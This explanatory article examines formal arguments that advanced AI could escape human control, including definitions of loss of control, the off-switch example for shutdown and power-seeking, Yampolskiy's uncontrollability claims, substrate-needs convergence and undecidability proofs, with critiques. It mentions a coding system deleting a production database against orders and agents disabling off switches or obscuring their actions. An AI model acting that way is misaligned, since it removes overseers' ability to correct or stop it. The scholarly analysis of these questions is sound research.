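# Formal arguments that advanced AI could escape human control, and how they are communicated

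## What the arguments claim

A formal argument about AI risk is one whose central step is a theorem, a statement proved about a mathematical model. Researchers have offered several such arguments that people could lose control of advanced AI. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing, long before the theorems. The theorems make it precise, but each holds only under assumptions that real systems may not meet. To judge them, a reader first needs to know what "loss of control" covers, and then needs some vocabulary from computability theory (the study of which questions a computer can answer) and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose).

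### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. In its severe form, nobody can reverse it. Published definitions share this core but differ on how bad the situation must get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large international group of experts, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a slightly different condition, that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary rulebook for companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, has a much broader definition, the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

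Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) discusses a coding system that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The event meets the Code's literal definition because nobody was reliably directing the system, but it doesn't meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s because control was easy to regain. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such minor incidents, because the Code reserves the term "systemic risk" for harms with a significant impact on the EU market.

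*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that she probably wants a restroom, and stops at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym because a workout would be good for her. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) renames aligned control "intention-based control" because "alignment" has a broader meaning in the field.

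As the car interprets orders more freely, the passenger decides less. Literal obedience is dangerous and sometimes impossible, since no machine can fully obey the order "Disobey me". Full delegation leaves the machine in charge, even if it treats the passenger well. Uuk and colleagues therefore place loss of control between these extremes, at the point where implicit or intention-based control fails and developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

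The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop checking because they trust the results. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine control through their own behavior, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making shutdown difficult. Someone may have designed or instructed a system to behave this way, or the behavior may be unintended. Most research concerns active, unintended loss of control, as do the theorems about power and shutdown. The theorems barely address passive loss of control, which can happen without any system resisting people. The report's 2026 edition discusses only active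 cases, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both.

Stix and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Apollo Research, sort by damage instead. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They then placed each scenario by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). That gave them three degrees:

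- Deviation causes limited harm that people can easily contain, as with the wiped database.
- Bounded loss of control causes great harm that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow even after they pull the systems offline.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main case.

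Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None fell below about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold the team adapted from a US government risk assessment, so the team does not count deviation as loss of control. The classification is rough because the team used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the two axes reflect a single measurement. The team also concedes that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate, which may inflate its share of the 12. Loss of control can be permanent without extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes among the irreversible outcomes a future in which humanity survives but is completely marginalised.

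The three schemes can all apply to the same event. Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid starts to block its operators' overrides, though nobody told it to, and engineers need a week of blackouts to replace it. One scheme would class this as a failure of implicit control, another as active and unintended, and the third as bounded. But the schemes can also conflict. In Yampolskiy's scheme, humans would have lost control if a benevolent machine decided everything, while Stix and colleagues consider only harmful outcomes.

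### Control and alignment

The *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends it to pursue.

A misaligned system can still be under control if it runs in a closed environment with few permissions and a working off switch. People disagree about whether such measures could contain a highly capable system. Aligning a system with one party can also reduce another party's control over it. For example, a chatbot that refuses a request because of its training is following its developer instead of its user.

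Uuk and colleagues hold that developers can still control a system that is perfectly aligned with them. Yampolskiy's car, which drives its passenger to the gym for her own good, seems to be a counterexample. If the developers intended the car to take orders, it is misaligned when it overrules her, but if they intended only her welfare, it may be perfectly aligned and still not stop when she asks. Such a car lacks corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators, which researchers often treat as a separate design problem.

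### Why researchers wanted theorems

Informal warnings had left many people unpersuaded. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* describe some experts who consider loss of control implausible and others who take even human extinction seriously. When Yampolskiy surveyed the debate in 2020, he found opinions, blog posts and forum comments on both sides, but no rigorous proof that control was possible or impossible. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who distinguishes between calling something "impossible" because of a mathematical proof from specified axioms and calling it that because "I can't see any way to do that."

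Anyone who disputes the conclusion of a proof has to say which assumption they reject. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted by Yampolskiy, also thought that a finding of impossibility would make it easier for everyone to coordinate on not building dangerous systems.

The claims now bear on law. The EU Code lists loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow the Code must include it when they identify the risks of their most advanced models. The Code names "power-seeking behaviour" and resistance to goal modification among the possible sources of the risk, and there are theorems about both. Signing is voluntary, but EU authorities accept the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose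 AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify and report. Regulators, and journalists who cover them, may well have to decide how much weight to give a theorem about power-seeking.

### Programs and questions about programs

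A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically, such as "read a number, add one, print the result." A universal machine can run any program. A laptop comes close, since the same hardware can play chess and run a payroll, but the mathematical version has unlimited memory. Because a program is a piece of text, one program can take another as its input, as a virus scanner does. A verifier, a procedure that judges whether a program or AI system meets a safety requirement, also takes what it judges as input.

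The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that counts down from ten and then exits will halt, while one that starts at one and keeps adding one until the total is negative will run forever, provided the machine can store numbers of any size. Other cases are much harder. For example, a program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. That program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false.

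A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Whether a whole number is even is decidable, because an algorithm can check the last digit. Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, whether a given program eventually stops, is not decidable. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms it whenever it holds and never confirms it when it does not. Halting is confirmable, because one can run the program and wait for it to stop. Running forever is not confirmable, because waiting never confirms it and no other procedure can confirm it in every case. Many safety requirements have the same form as running forever, because they require that something never happen.

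An undecidability result proves that no method can meet the requirement in every case the model covers. It is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how common the hard cases are. Even Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, grants that they can verify a static tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it completely.

### Agents and what they maximise

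In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to its situation. A robot that fetches coffee is a clearer example than a thermostat, which barely qualifies. The systems now called "AI agents" in the industry, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little oversight, are a special case.

The robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each state, such as pouring coffee when it is at the machine and going to the office when its cup is full. Its reward function gives each state or outcome a number, say 1 for coffee on the desk and 0 for everything else. A Markov decision process is a model made up of the states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probability of every next state given the present state and action. For example, if the robot rolls forward in the corridor, it might reach the office with probability 0.9 and stay stuck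 with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and it otherwise succeeds. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Much of the theory concerns optimal policies, which are those with the highest expected total.

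### Theorem, model and linking premises

The robot example becomes a small but complete formal argument if the robot can also disable its off switch before it sets off, without losing any utility. Let *p* be the probability that someone would otherwise switch it off before it delivers. The robot's expected utility is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so disabling the switch is the optimal policy whenever *p* is greater than zero. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the idea as "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead," a line that the *International AI Safety Report* repeats.

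The theorem here is the statement about the optimal policy, and nobody can reasonably dispute it. The model is the small world in which the theorem holds, with two actions, a single reward and free access to the switch. The theorem applies to a real robot only with linking premises, which are unproved assumptions that connect the model to real systems. The robot would have to act roughly as an expected-utility maximiser, with coffee as its only objective and no weight on obeying people. It would also have to be able to reach the switch and have somehow learned that the switch matters.

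Small changes to the model can reverse the result. Suppose disabling the switch reduces the robot's utility by *c*. The robot then expects 1 − *c* if it disables the switch and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, so disabling is better only when *c* is less than *p*. With a 10 per cent chance of shutdown and a reduction of 0.2, the robot does better to leave the switch alone.

Experiments can also help test linking premises. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a game-playing system that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin. In training, the coin had always appeared in the same place. When it appeared somewhere else, the system ignored it and went to the old place. Although the reward function accurately recorded what the researchers had rewarded, it was a poor guide to what the system had learned to do. This counts against predicting a system's future behaviour directly from its reward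 function. The result is hardly reassuring, though, because it also means that developers may not know what their system is pursuing.

The same report examines published models of power-seeking in the same way. Some key models falsely assume that all the ways a system might generalise from its training are equally likely. Many also rely on an AI system's "goals", which researchers do not yet understand well and cannot directly observe in general-purpose AI models. The theorems remain valid despite both objections, but they do not directly show that real systems are likely to undermine control.

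### The families of argument

Some of the arguments concern what people can find out about a system. Arguments from undecidability show that no verifier can correctly judge every possible program, because such a verifier would also solve the halting problem. Arguments from computational complexity apply even to finite machines, where a correct answer always exists but may take longer to compute than anyone can wait. Arguments about testing rest on the fact that a system can pass every test its developers have time to run and still fail in a situation they didn't test.

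Other arguments concern what a goal-directed system has reason to do. Some show how a small mismatch between what people want and a proxy objective, the measurable objective that stands in for it, can become serious as a system optimises harder. The power-seeking theorems are a mathematical counterpart to instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources or survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals. In the best-known of these theorems, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. "Power" here means an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state, not domination over anyone. The shutdown theorems set out the conditions under which an agent has reason to resist being switched off, to cause the shutdown itself, or to leave the decision to its operators.

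## Telling a proof from an argument

Claims that people cannot control advanced AI often mix theorems with definitions, forecasts and analogies. A reader can usually separate these without following the proof. Take the claim "mathematics shows that nobody can check whether an AI is safe", and suppose the theorem behind it is Turing's result about the halting problem. These steps, taken in order, show how much of the claim the theorem supports:

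1. Find the exact statement, with its definitions. Turing's theorem is about whether programs halt, and safety doesn't come into it. Strict definitions can also do most of the work. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that complete control is unattainable, where complete control means full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. People could fall well short of that and still be able to stop a system.
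2. Read the quantifiers, the words such as "every" and "some". Turing showed that for every checking method there is some program on which it fails. He did not show that some program defeats every method. In fact no such program exists: any given program either halts or runs forever, so either the method that always answers "halts" or the one that always answers "runs forever" is right about it. (Nobody may know which, so this is small comfort in practice.) "No method works for all systems" doesn't imply "no method works for this system".
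3. Ask whether it is a worst-case result. Turing's is, so the hard programs may be ones that nobody would want to build.
4. List the model's assumptions. Here the machine has unlimited memory, the program can be anything at all, and the method must always answer and never err.
5. List the linking premises. To get from halting to AI safety, someone has to add that the safety question is at least as hard as the halting question, and that developers need a method that covers every possible program.
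6. Ask which assumption an engineer could drop, and at what price. A verifier could answer "don't know" and reject the system, for example. It would then turn away some safe systems, which may or may not matter.

Linking premises are the hardest to list because people often leave them out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated over 90 per cent of their factual premises but left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated, so missing definitions are worth looking for first.

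### Five kinds of impossibility result

Undecidability is only one source of impossibility results. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, listed more than 40 results and conjectures relevant to AI and sorted them by the mechanism that makes the task impossible:

- Deduction: reasoning cannot reach certainty in every case. The standard example is Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from halting to nearly every property of what a program does.
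- Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same observations, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants, for instance. A person who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well.
- Induction: a finite amount of experience fits many different theories. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.
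- Tradeoffs: several desirable properties cannot all hold at once. Arrow's theorem establishes this for voting systems that combine individual rankings into a collective one.
- Intractability: an answer exists but takes too many resources to find. Suppose a machine judges an action by checking everything that might follow. With 5 agents, 10 possible actions each and 10 steps, there are 10<sup>50</sup> sequences to check.

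These mechanisms leave an engineer with different options. Extra assumptions can help with indistinguishability and induction. For example, the no-free-lunch result fails when the problems have structure an algorithm can exploit, as real problems generally do. A faster computer may help with intractability but not with a tradeoff.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also recorded whether anyone had proved each result. They marked Rice's and Arrow's theorems as proved, and Goodhart's law (a measure tends to fail once people optimise for it) as unproved. They also marked as unproved the claim that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible. They listed the uncontrollability of AI, Yampolskiy's own result, as proved, but noted that the proof is not rigorous and holds "under degenerate conditions".

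In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded that the deductive results, which they consider the most damning for AI safety, rule out only 100 per cent guarantees, and that probabilistic guarantees "are attainable". This is more optimistic than the survey can justify for advanced AI, because a probabilistic guarantee also needs assumptions about which situations the system will meet. They left open how high a probability would be enough.

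### Yampolskiy's case

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a much stronger conclusion. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and answers that it can't. On his account, no design exists for a controlled superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). He later made the case in a book that the press covered.

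Yampolskiy's formal claim is only that under each of his four kinds of control (explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated), people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". He deliberately chose the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could control simpler systems too. But even if the worst case is impossible to control, the easier ones may still be possible, and he left those for future work. He expects that technology will eventually force people to face the worst case, but this is a forecast rather than part of the formal claim.

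The part closest to a proof concerns explicit control, under which the AI takes orders literally. Someone gives the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. The reasoning is sound if the order applies to itself, and it shows that no agent can obey every order people can phrase.

The proof does not depend on the machine's intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that it also applies to explicit control of any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to self-control. They take this odd consequence as a sign that the notion of explicit control needs more work. An engineer could also easily avoid the paradox by having the machine reject contradictory orders or by giving it a short list of permitted ones, such as "stop" and "continue". A machine that fails to follow one contradictory order is "uncontrolled"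 only by the proof's definition.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem inspired Yampolskiy's paradox, but the paradox does not follow from the theorem. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) separates analogy from proof more carefully. It calls its comparison with Gödel's results "a historical analogy for orientation" and states that its own impossibility results are not corollaries of his.

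Yampolskiy's argument about delegated control, where the AI decides what is best for people, is philosophical. He considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy calls present humanity H<sub>0</sub> and the improved version H<sub>10000000</sub>, and argues that present humanity would find the improved version's values unacceptable, so the AI would have to impose those values or replace the people. He uses the symbols only as labels and derives nothing from them. His argument depends heavily on the premise that a superior adviser must have different values from ours, since otherwise it would be of little use. This seems wrong, because a doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still be useful by knowing more medicine.

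That leaves implicit and aligned control, the middle ground where most practical proposals would fall. Yampolskiy describes both as compromises that trade safety against control "without guaranteeing either", and draws curves on which control falls as capability rises, but he doesn't derive them. He also allows that a system at some point of balance could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk", which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. A reader who commented on von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the paper agreed that controlling superintelligence raises severe problems, but found no support for the assertion that nothing between the two extremes could work.

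#### Evidence from other fields

The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors thought that this summary featured some of the weakest parts of the paper and gave too little credit to its survey of impossibility results from other fields. The survey rests on the valid principle that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another unsolvable problem. But someone has to show in each case that the first problem does require solving the second, and the paper mostly offers quotations instead. Yampolskiy quotes at length to avoid slanting the evidence. He admits that this forces him to "cherry-pick quotes" and urges readers to consult the originals.

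One of Yampolskiy's better examples comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem proves that the simplest of the optimal regulators of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy argues that because people cannot model a superintelligence, they cannot control one. But the theorem covers only regulators that do the best possible job, and, as Brcic and Yampolskiy note, a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. For example, a thermostat keeps a house comfortable with a very poor model of the weather.

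Yampolskiy also argues that whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so people would first need another controlled superintelligence, and so on without end. This worry is plausible, but no theorem supports it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) replies to a similar premise. To get past its restrictions quickly, a system would have to find a flaw, have the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether a particular system could do all that depends on how people built it.

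On the podcast, Yampolskiy compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues classify the impossibility of such machines as a factual premise and the comparison as a definitional one. The argument depends on the comparison, because physics forbids perpetual motion but no known law forbids lasting control. Yampolskiy also assumes that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Koçak and colleagues add the unstated premise that nobody has ever managed this. That record is worrying, but it is evidence from experience rather than a proof.

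#### From "not certain" to "not possible"

Yampolskiy's step from "no 100 per cent guarantee" to "no adequate control" requires the premise that anything less than complete safety is inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. The premise is stronger than it may seem, because he is talking about permanent control. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty over a long enough time.

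But this depends on the risk staying constant. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total risk never reaches 2 per cent. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on what a real impossibility proof would have to establish. One option is to show that an AI cannot modify itself many times with both "knowable stability" in its goals and a low cumulative probability of failure, a claim the "Disobey!" paradox does not address.

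### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy also defends his position by observing that computer scientists normally make sure a problem isn't known to be unsolvable before they spend resources on it, yet nobody has shown this for AI control. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls the problem solvable. Ideally, they would give a constructive proof, which supplies a working method.

The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled leaves the question open and doesn't show that control is impossible. "No design can work" is also a very strong claim because, as Yudkowsky points out in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, it covers every possible mind and a single counterexample would refute it. A constructive proof that control is possible would more or less be the solution, so it is strange to ask for one before the research begins. Christiano adds that early failures are weak evidence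 that a problem is hard, unless they lead to proofs of impossibility.

The demand makes much more sense as a rule about what people may build. If a company's system could kill people who never agreed to the risk, the company should have to supply the evidence, even if control later turns out to be possible. *Position* (2026), a position paper on controllability, makes a moderate version of this demand. It calls for evidence that high-risk systems "remain governable" when their objectives, tools or actions begin to diverge from what people intend. The paper's case doesn't rest on an impossibility theorem, and developers could try to meet its standard with tests and engineering. Yampolskiy would want more, since he rejects partial safety where extinction is possible, and the dispute is then about how much risk to accept and for whom.

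### Landry and Ellen's convergence argument

The philosopher Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen go further than Yampolskiy. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean machinery that learns and maintains itself without human help, would eventually kill everyone even if its designers gave it good goals. Ellen writes in *The convergent dynamic we missed* that AGI "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans". Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

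Will Petillo, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, set out the argument in nine steps with Ellen's help. It treats an AGI as a changing population of parts. The argument holds that no system, however intelligent, can sense, predict and correct all the effects of its actions. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself will therefore change in unforeseen ways, and some changes will make a part better at lasting and spreading. As in biological evolution, such parts become more common and gradually displace those that serve the original goals. Machines also need conditions that are deadly to living things (chip production involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C), and because they would outcompete life, they would eventually make Earth uninhabitable. Landry and Ellen call this process "substrate-needs convergence". Unlike instrumental convergence, it doesn't require any system to plan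 or to seek power.

Most of these premises are at least plausible. The critical one is the fifth, that the control needed to preserve the original goals is always greater than the control available to any system. Petillo says he does not prove it and claims only that the overall argument is plausible. He offers an analogy instead. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the random motions of its atoms average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting each other are hard to predict because small errors grow. If the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, control will eventually fail.

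In the comments on Petillo's post, one critic accepted that some errors are inevitable but not that they must build up. The critic argued that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a superintelligence could presumably add better backups. Defenders replied that backups work well for aircraft, whose software doesn't constantly change, but that an AGI would keep acquiring new parts and code. Ellen added that error correction removes only the faults it can detect, leaving the rest to spread. Another critic suggested that an aligned AI could have many copies of itself check one another's software, or could foresee the problem and shut itself down. Ellen answered that this assumes the AI would stay aligned, which is the point in dispute.

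The replies give good reason to think that some faults would escape correction, but this isn't enough to establish the fifth premise. Suppose each faulty part produces an average of *m* new faulty parts before something removes it. If *m* is below one, each line of faults dies out and faults stay rare even though new ones keep appearing, but if *m* is above one, they can take over. To establish the premise in this simple model, Landry and Ellen would have to show that *m* eventually rises above one for every possible design and every method of correction. They would still have to show that the spread of such parts leads to human extinction.

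Landry has written out his reasoning in a combination of computer programs and his own analytical language, which other researchers cannot readily check. Ellen's project proposal, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, acknowledged that "no theorem has been constructed in mathematical notation" that proves the result from empirically sound premises. It proposed starting from a toy model by the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which simple mathematical functions stand in for the AGI and for the system meant to keep it aligned. The functions vary in complexity and in "hashiness", or how thoroughly they mix information. The aim was to find when one function can no longer keep the other's output within bounds. The proposal left the convergence on extinction for later work. The reading list for the June 2025 *Limits to Control Workshop* still gave a paper on control limits by Sandberg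 and two colleagues as forthcoming.

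## Undecidability and incompleteness

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof takes a few lines and is correct, whereas Landry and Ellen never reached a theorem about AGI. People dispute whether the result applies to any AI system that someone would sensibly build.

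### From halting to harm

In the model, a superintelligent machine runs a program *R* on an input *D*, which represents the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. Containing it requires two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and "false" otherwise. Control(*R*, *D*) blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it if Harm returns "false". The paper assumes a precise definition of harm, so the result doesn't depend on the word being vague.

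Suppose that Harm exists, always finishes and never errs. A contradiction follows in five steps:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* only computes and has no contact with the outside world, so running it cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two lines. The first runs *T*(*I*) to the end. The second calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
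3. If *T*(*I*) halts, HaltHarm reaches its second line and does harm. If *T*(*I*) runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far and is harmless.
4. Give HaltHarm to Harm. The answer "true" means that *T*(*I*) halts, and "false" means that it runs forever.
5. Harm therefore solves the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm, because Harm only inspects its text. The paper also asserts that any solution would have to simulate *R*(*D*) in isolation, and its abstract relies on this claim. The proof doesn't need the claim, which is doubtful because a verifier can clear a program without running it if the program plainly contains no harmful instruction and no way to acquire one.

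So far the theorem is about arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence through a separate assumption, which they defend in only a sentence or two. They argue that because *R* and *D* are "arbitrarily complex", *R* must be able to simulate a universal machine, and its language must contain at least one harmful operation. Such a machine could run HaltHarm if its input supplied *T* and *I*. Predicting what this one machine will do across all its possible inputs is then as hard as the halting problem, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

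The paper acknowledges that, despite its result, people can predict some programs, and that approximate methods could in the best case bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero. The claim about errors is too pessimistic, because a verifier that may answer "don't know" never has to make one. Such a verifier fails the paper's definition of containment only because the definition also requires it to let every harmless program run.

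### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that undecidability extends far beyond halting. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, meaning what output, if any, it gives for each input. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no non-trivial semantic property is decidable. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one input, as a simple password checker should.

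The proof uses the same trick as HaltHarm. It starts with a property that a program lacks if it never answers anything, and a program *q* that has the property. (If programs that never answer do have the property, the proof uses its opposite.) A new program, given any input *y*, first runs *T*(*I*) and then returns *q*(*y*). If *T*(*I*) halts, the new program behaves exactly like *q*, so it has the property. If *T*(*I*) runs forever, the new program never answers, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decides the property could therefore be used to decide halting.

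Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, applying it to "any non-trivial property" and leaving out the word "semantic". Being less than a page long is a non-trivial property of a program, yet anyone can check it. The omission matters because they apply the theorem to the property "display superintelligence" and conclude that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

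Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligence probably isn't a semantic property. A version of ChatGPT that gave the same replies but took a year over each would have identical input-output behaviour, yet many people would call it less intelligent. Containment may not be semantic either, since one of two programs with the same output might write a secret to memory and then erase it, letting anyone watching the memory read it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover non-semantic properties, so Fox concludes that the undecidability of intelligence and containment remains unproved, although he still expects containment to be undecidable. This is a good objection to the generalisation, but it doesn't affect the HaltHarm proof, which never uses Rice's theorem.

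### The Cambridge reply

The result reached the public through press coverage and the Max Planck Society's press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge thought that many summaries had misread it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics and traces its core to Rice. But it argues that engineers don't need a method that works for arbitrary programs, because they study particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Researchers have even verified that an operating system was correctly implemented.

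CSER also rejects the assumption about superintelligence. Designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can in principle work through any program, but the programs people carry out follow some logic.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing in their paper, as in its 2016 preprint, that restricting the class of programs "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". On their account, a superintelligent machine would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any program), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They write that this "seems unavoidable" if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

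CSER's reading of what the theorem shows is the stronger one. A language that can express any program can also express simple ones, and a program that just prints "I am not dangerous" is predictable in any language. Powerful sensors don't make a program universal either. The claim that useful systems must be able to run any program is a forecast about engineering. Supporting it would take an argument that hard problems require such a system, but the paper only gives examples of hard problems.

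CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls "a great potential source of risk", and it doesn't claim that advanced AI will be predictable in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident for practical purposes that none will start a nuclear war, but they caution that this confidence may not carry over to machines that learn and adapt.

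CSER's reply is harder to defend where it says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". The study of very small programs suggests that extremely obscure behaviour, at least, can arise without any effort.

### Busy beavers

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Its program is a table with one row for each of its states. When started on a blank tape, some machines with *n* states and two symbols halt and others run forever. *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. An algorithm that computed *S*(*n*) for every *n* would let people decide whether any of these machines halts by running it for *S*(*n*) steps and checking whether it had stopped. No algorithm can decide this for every *n*, so *S* is uncomputable.

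Alfonseca and colleagues used this problem to show how hard containment would be. Both their 2021 article and its 2016 preprint, also titled *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, report that about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. They suggested that if people could not work out what such small machines do, inspecting a superintelligence would surely be harder.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have now settled all of them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* proves that *S*(5) is 47,176,870. In 1990 the researcher Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove this value. There are more than 16 trillion five-state machines, but by leaving out redundant ones the team needed to examine only 181,385,789. It ran them through "deciders", algorithms that each settle a large family of machines. The deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual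 proofs. One of these falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps. The whole argument was verified with Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

The general question is still undecidable, and the result doesn't contradict Alfonseca and colleagues, who noted that an undecidable question can still be answered for any given *n*. But the result shows that cases nobody has settled may still be solvable. Without a universal method, progress comes from new deciders that each cover some more machines, and from individual work on the exceptions, which for one machine came to almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

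Six-state machines are less encouraging, because they include open cases that Blanchard and colleagues believe to be mathematically hard. Nobody designed these machines to be difficult; they appear in the list of all possible machines. This is evidence against CSER's remark about deliberate effort, although engineers don't pick their programs from such a list.

Larger machines can encode famous problems. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and a 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false.

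### Harmless programs without a proof

Researchers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. This follows from the second of two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Both apply to any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. The first is that such a system leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The second is that it cannot prove its own consistency, and proving that the 748-state machine never halts would amount to proving that ZF is consistent.

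Using this machine as *T* in HaltHarm gives a program that does harm only if ZF contains a contradiction. Hardly any mathematician expects one, so the program is almost certainly harmless, but ZF cannot prove that it is.

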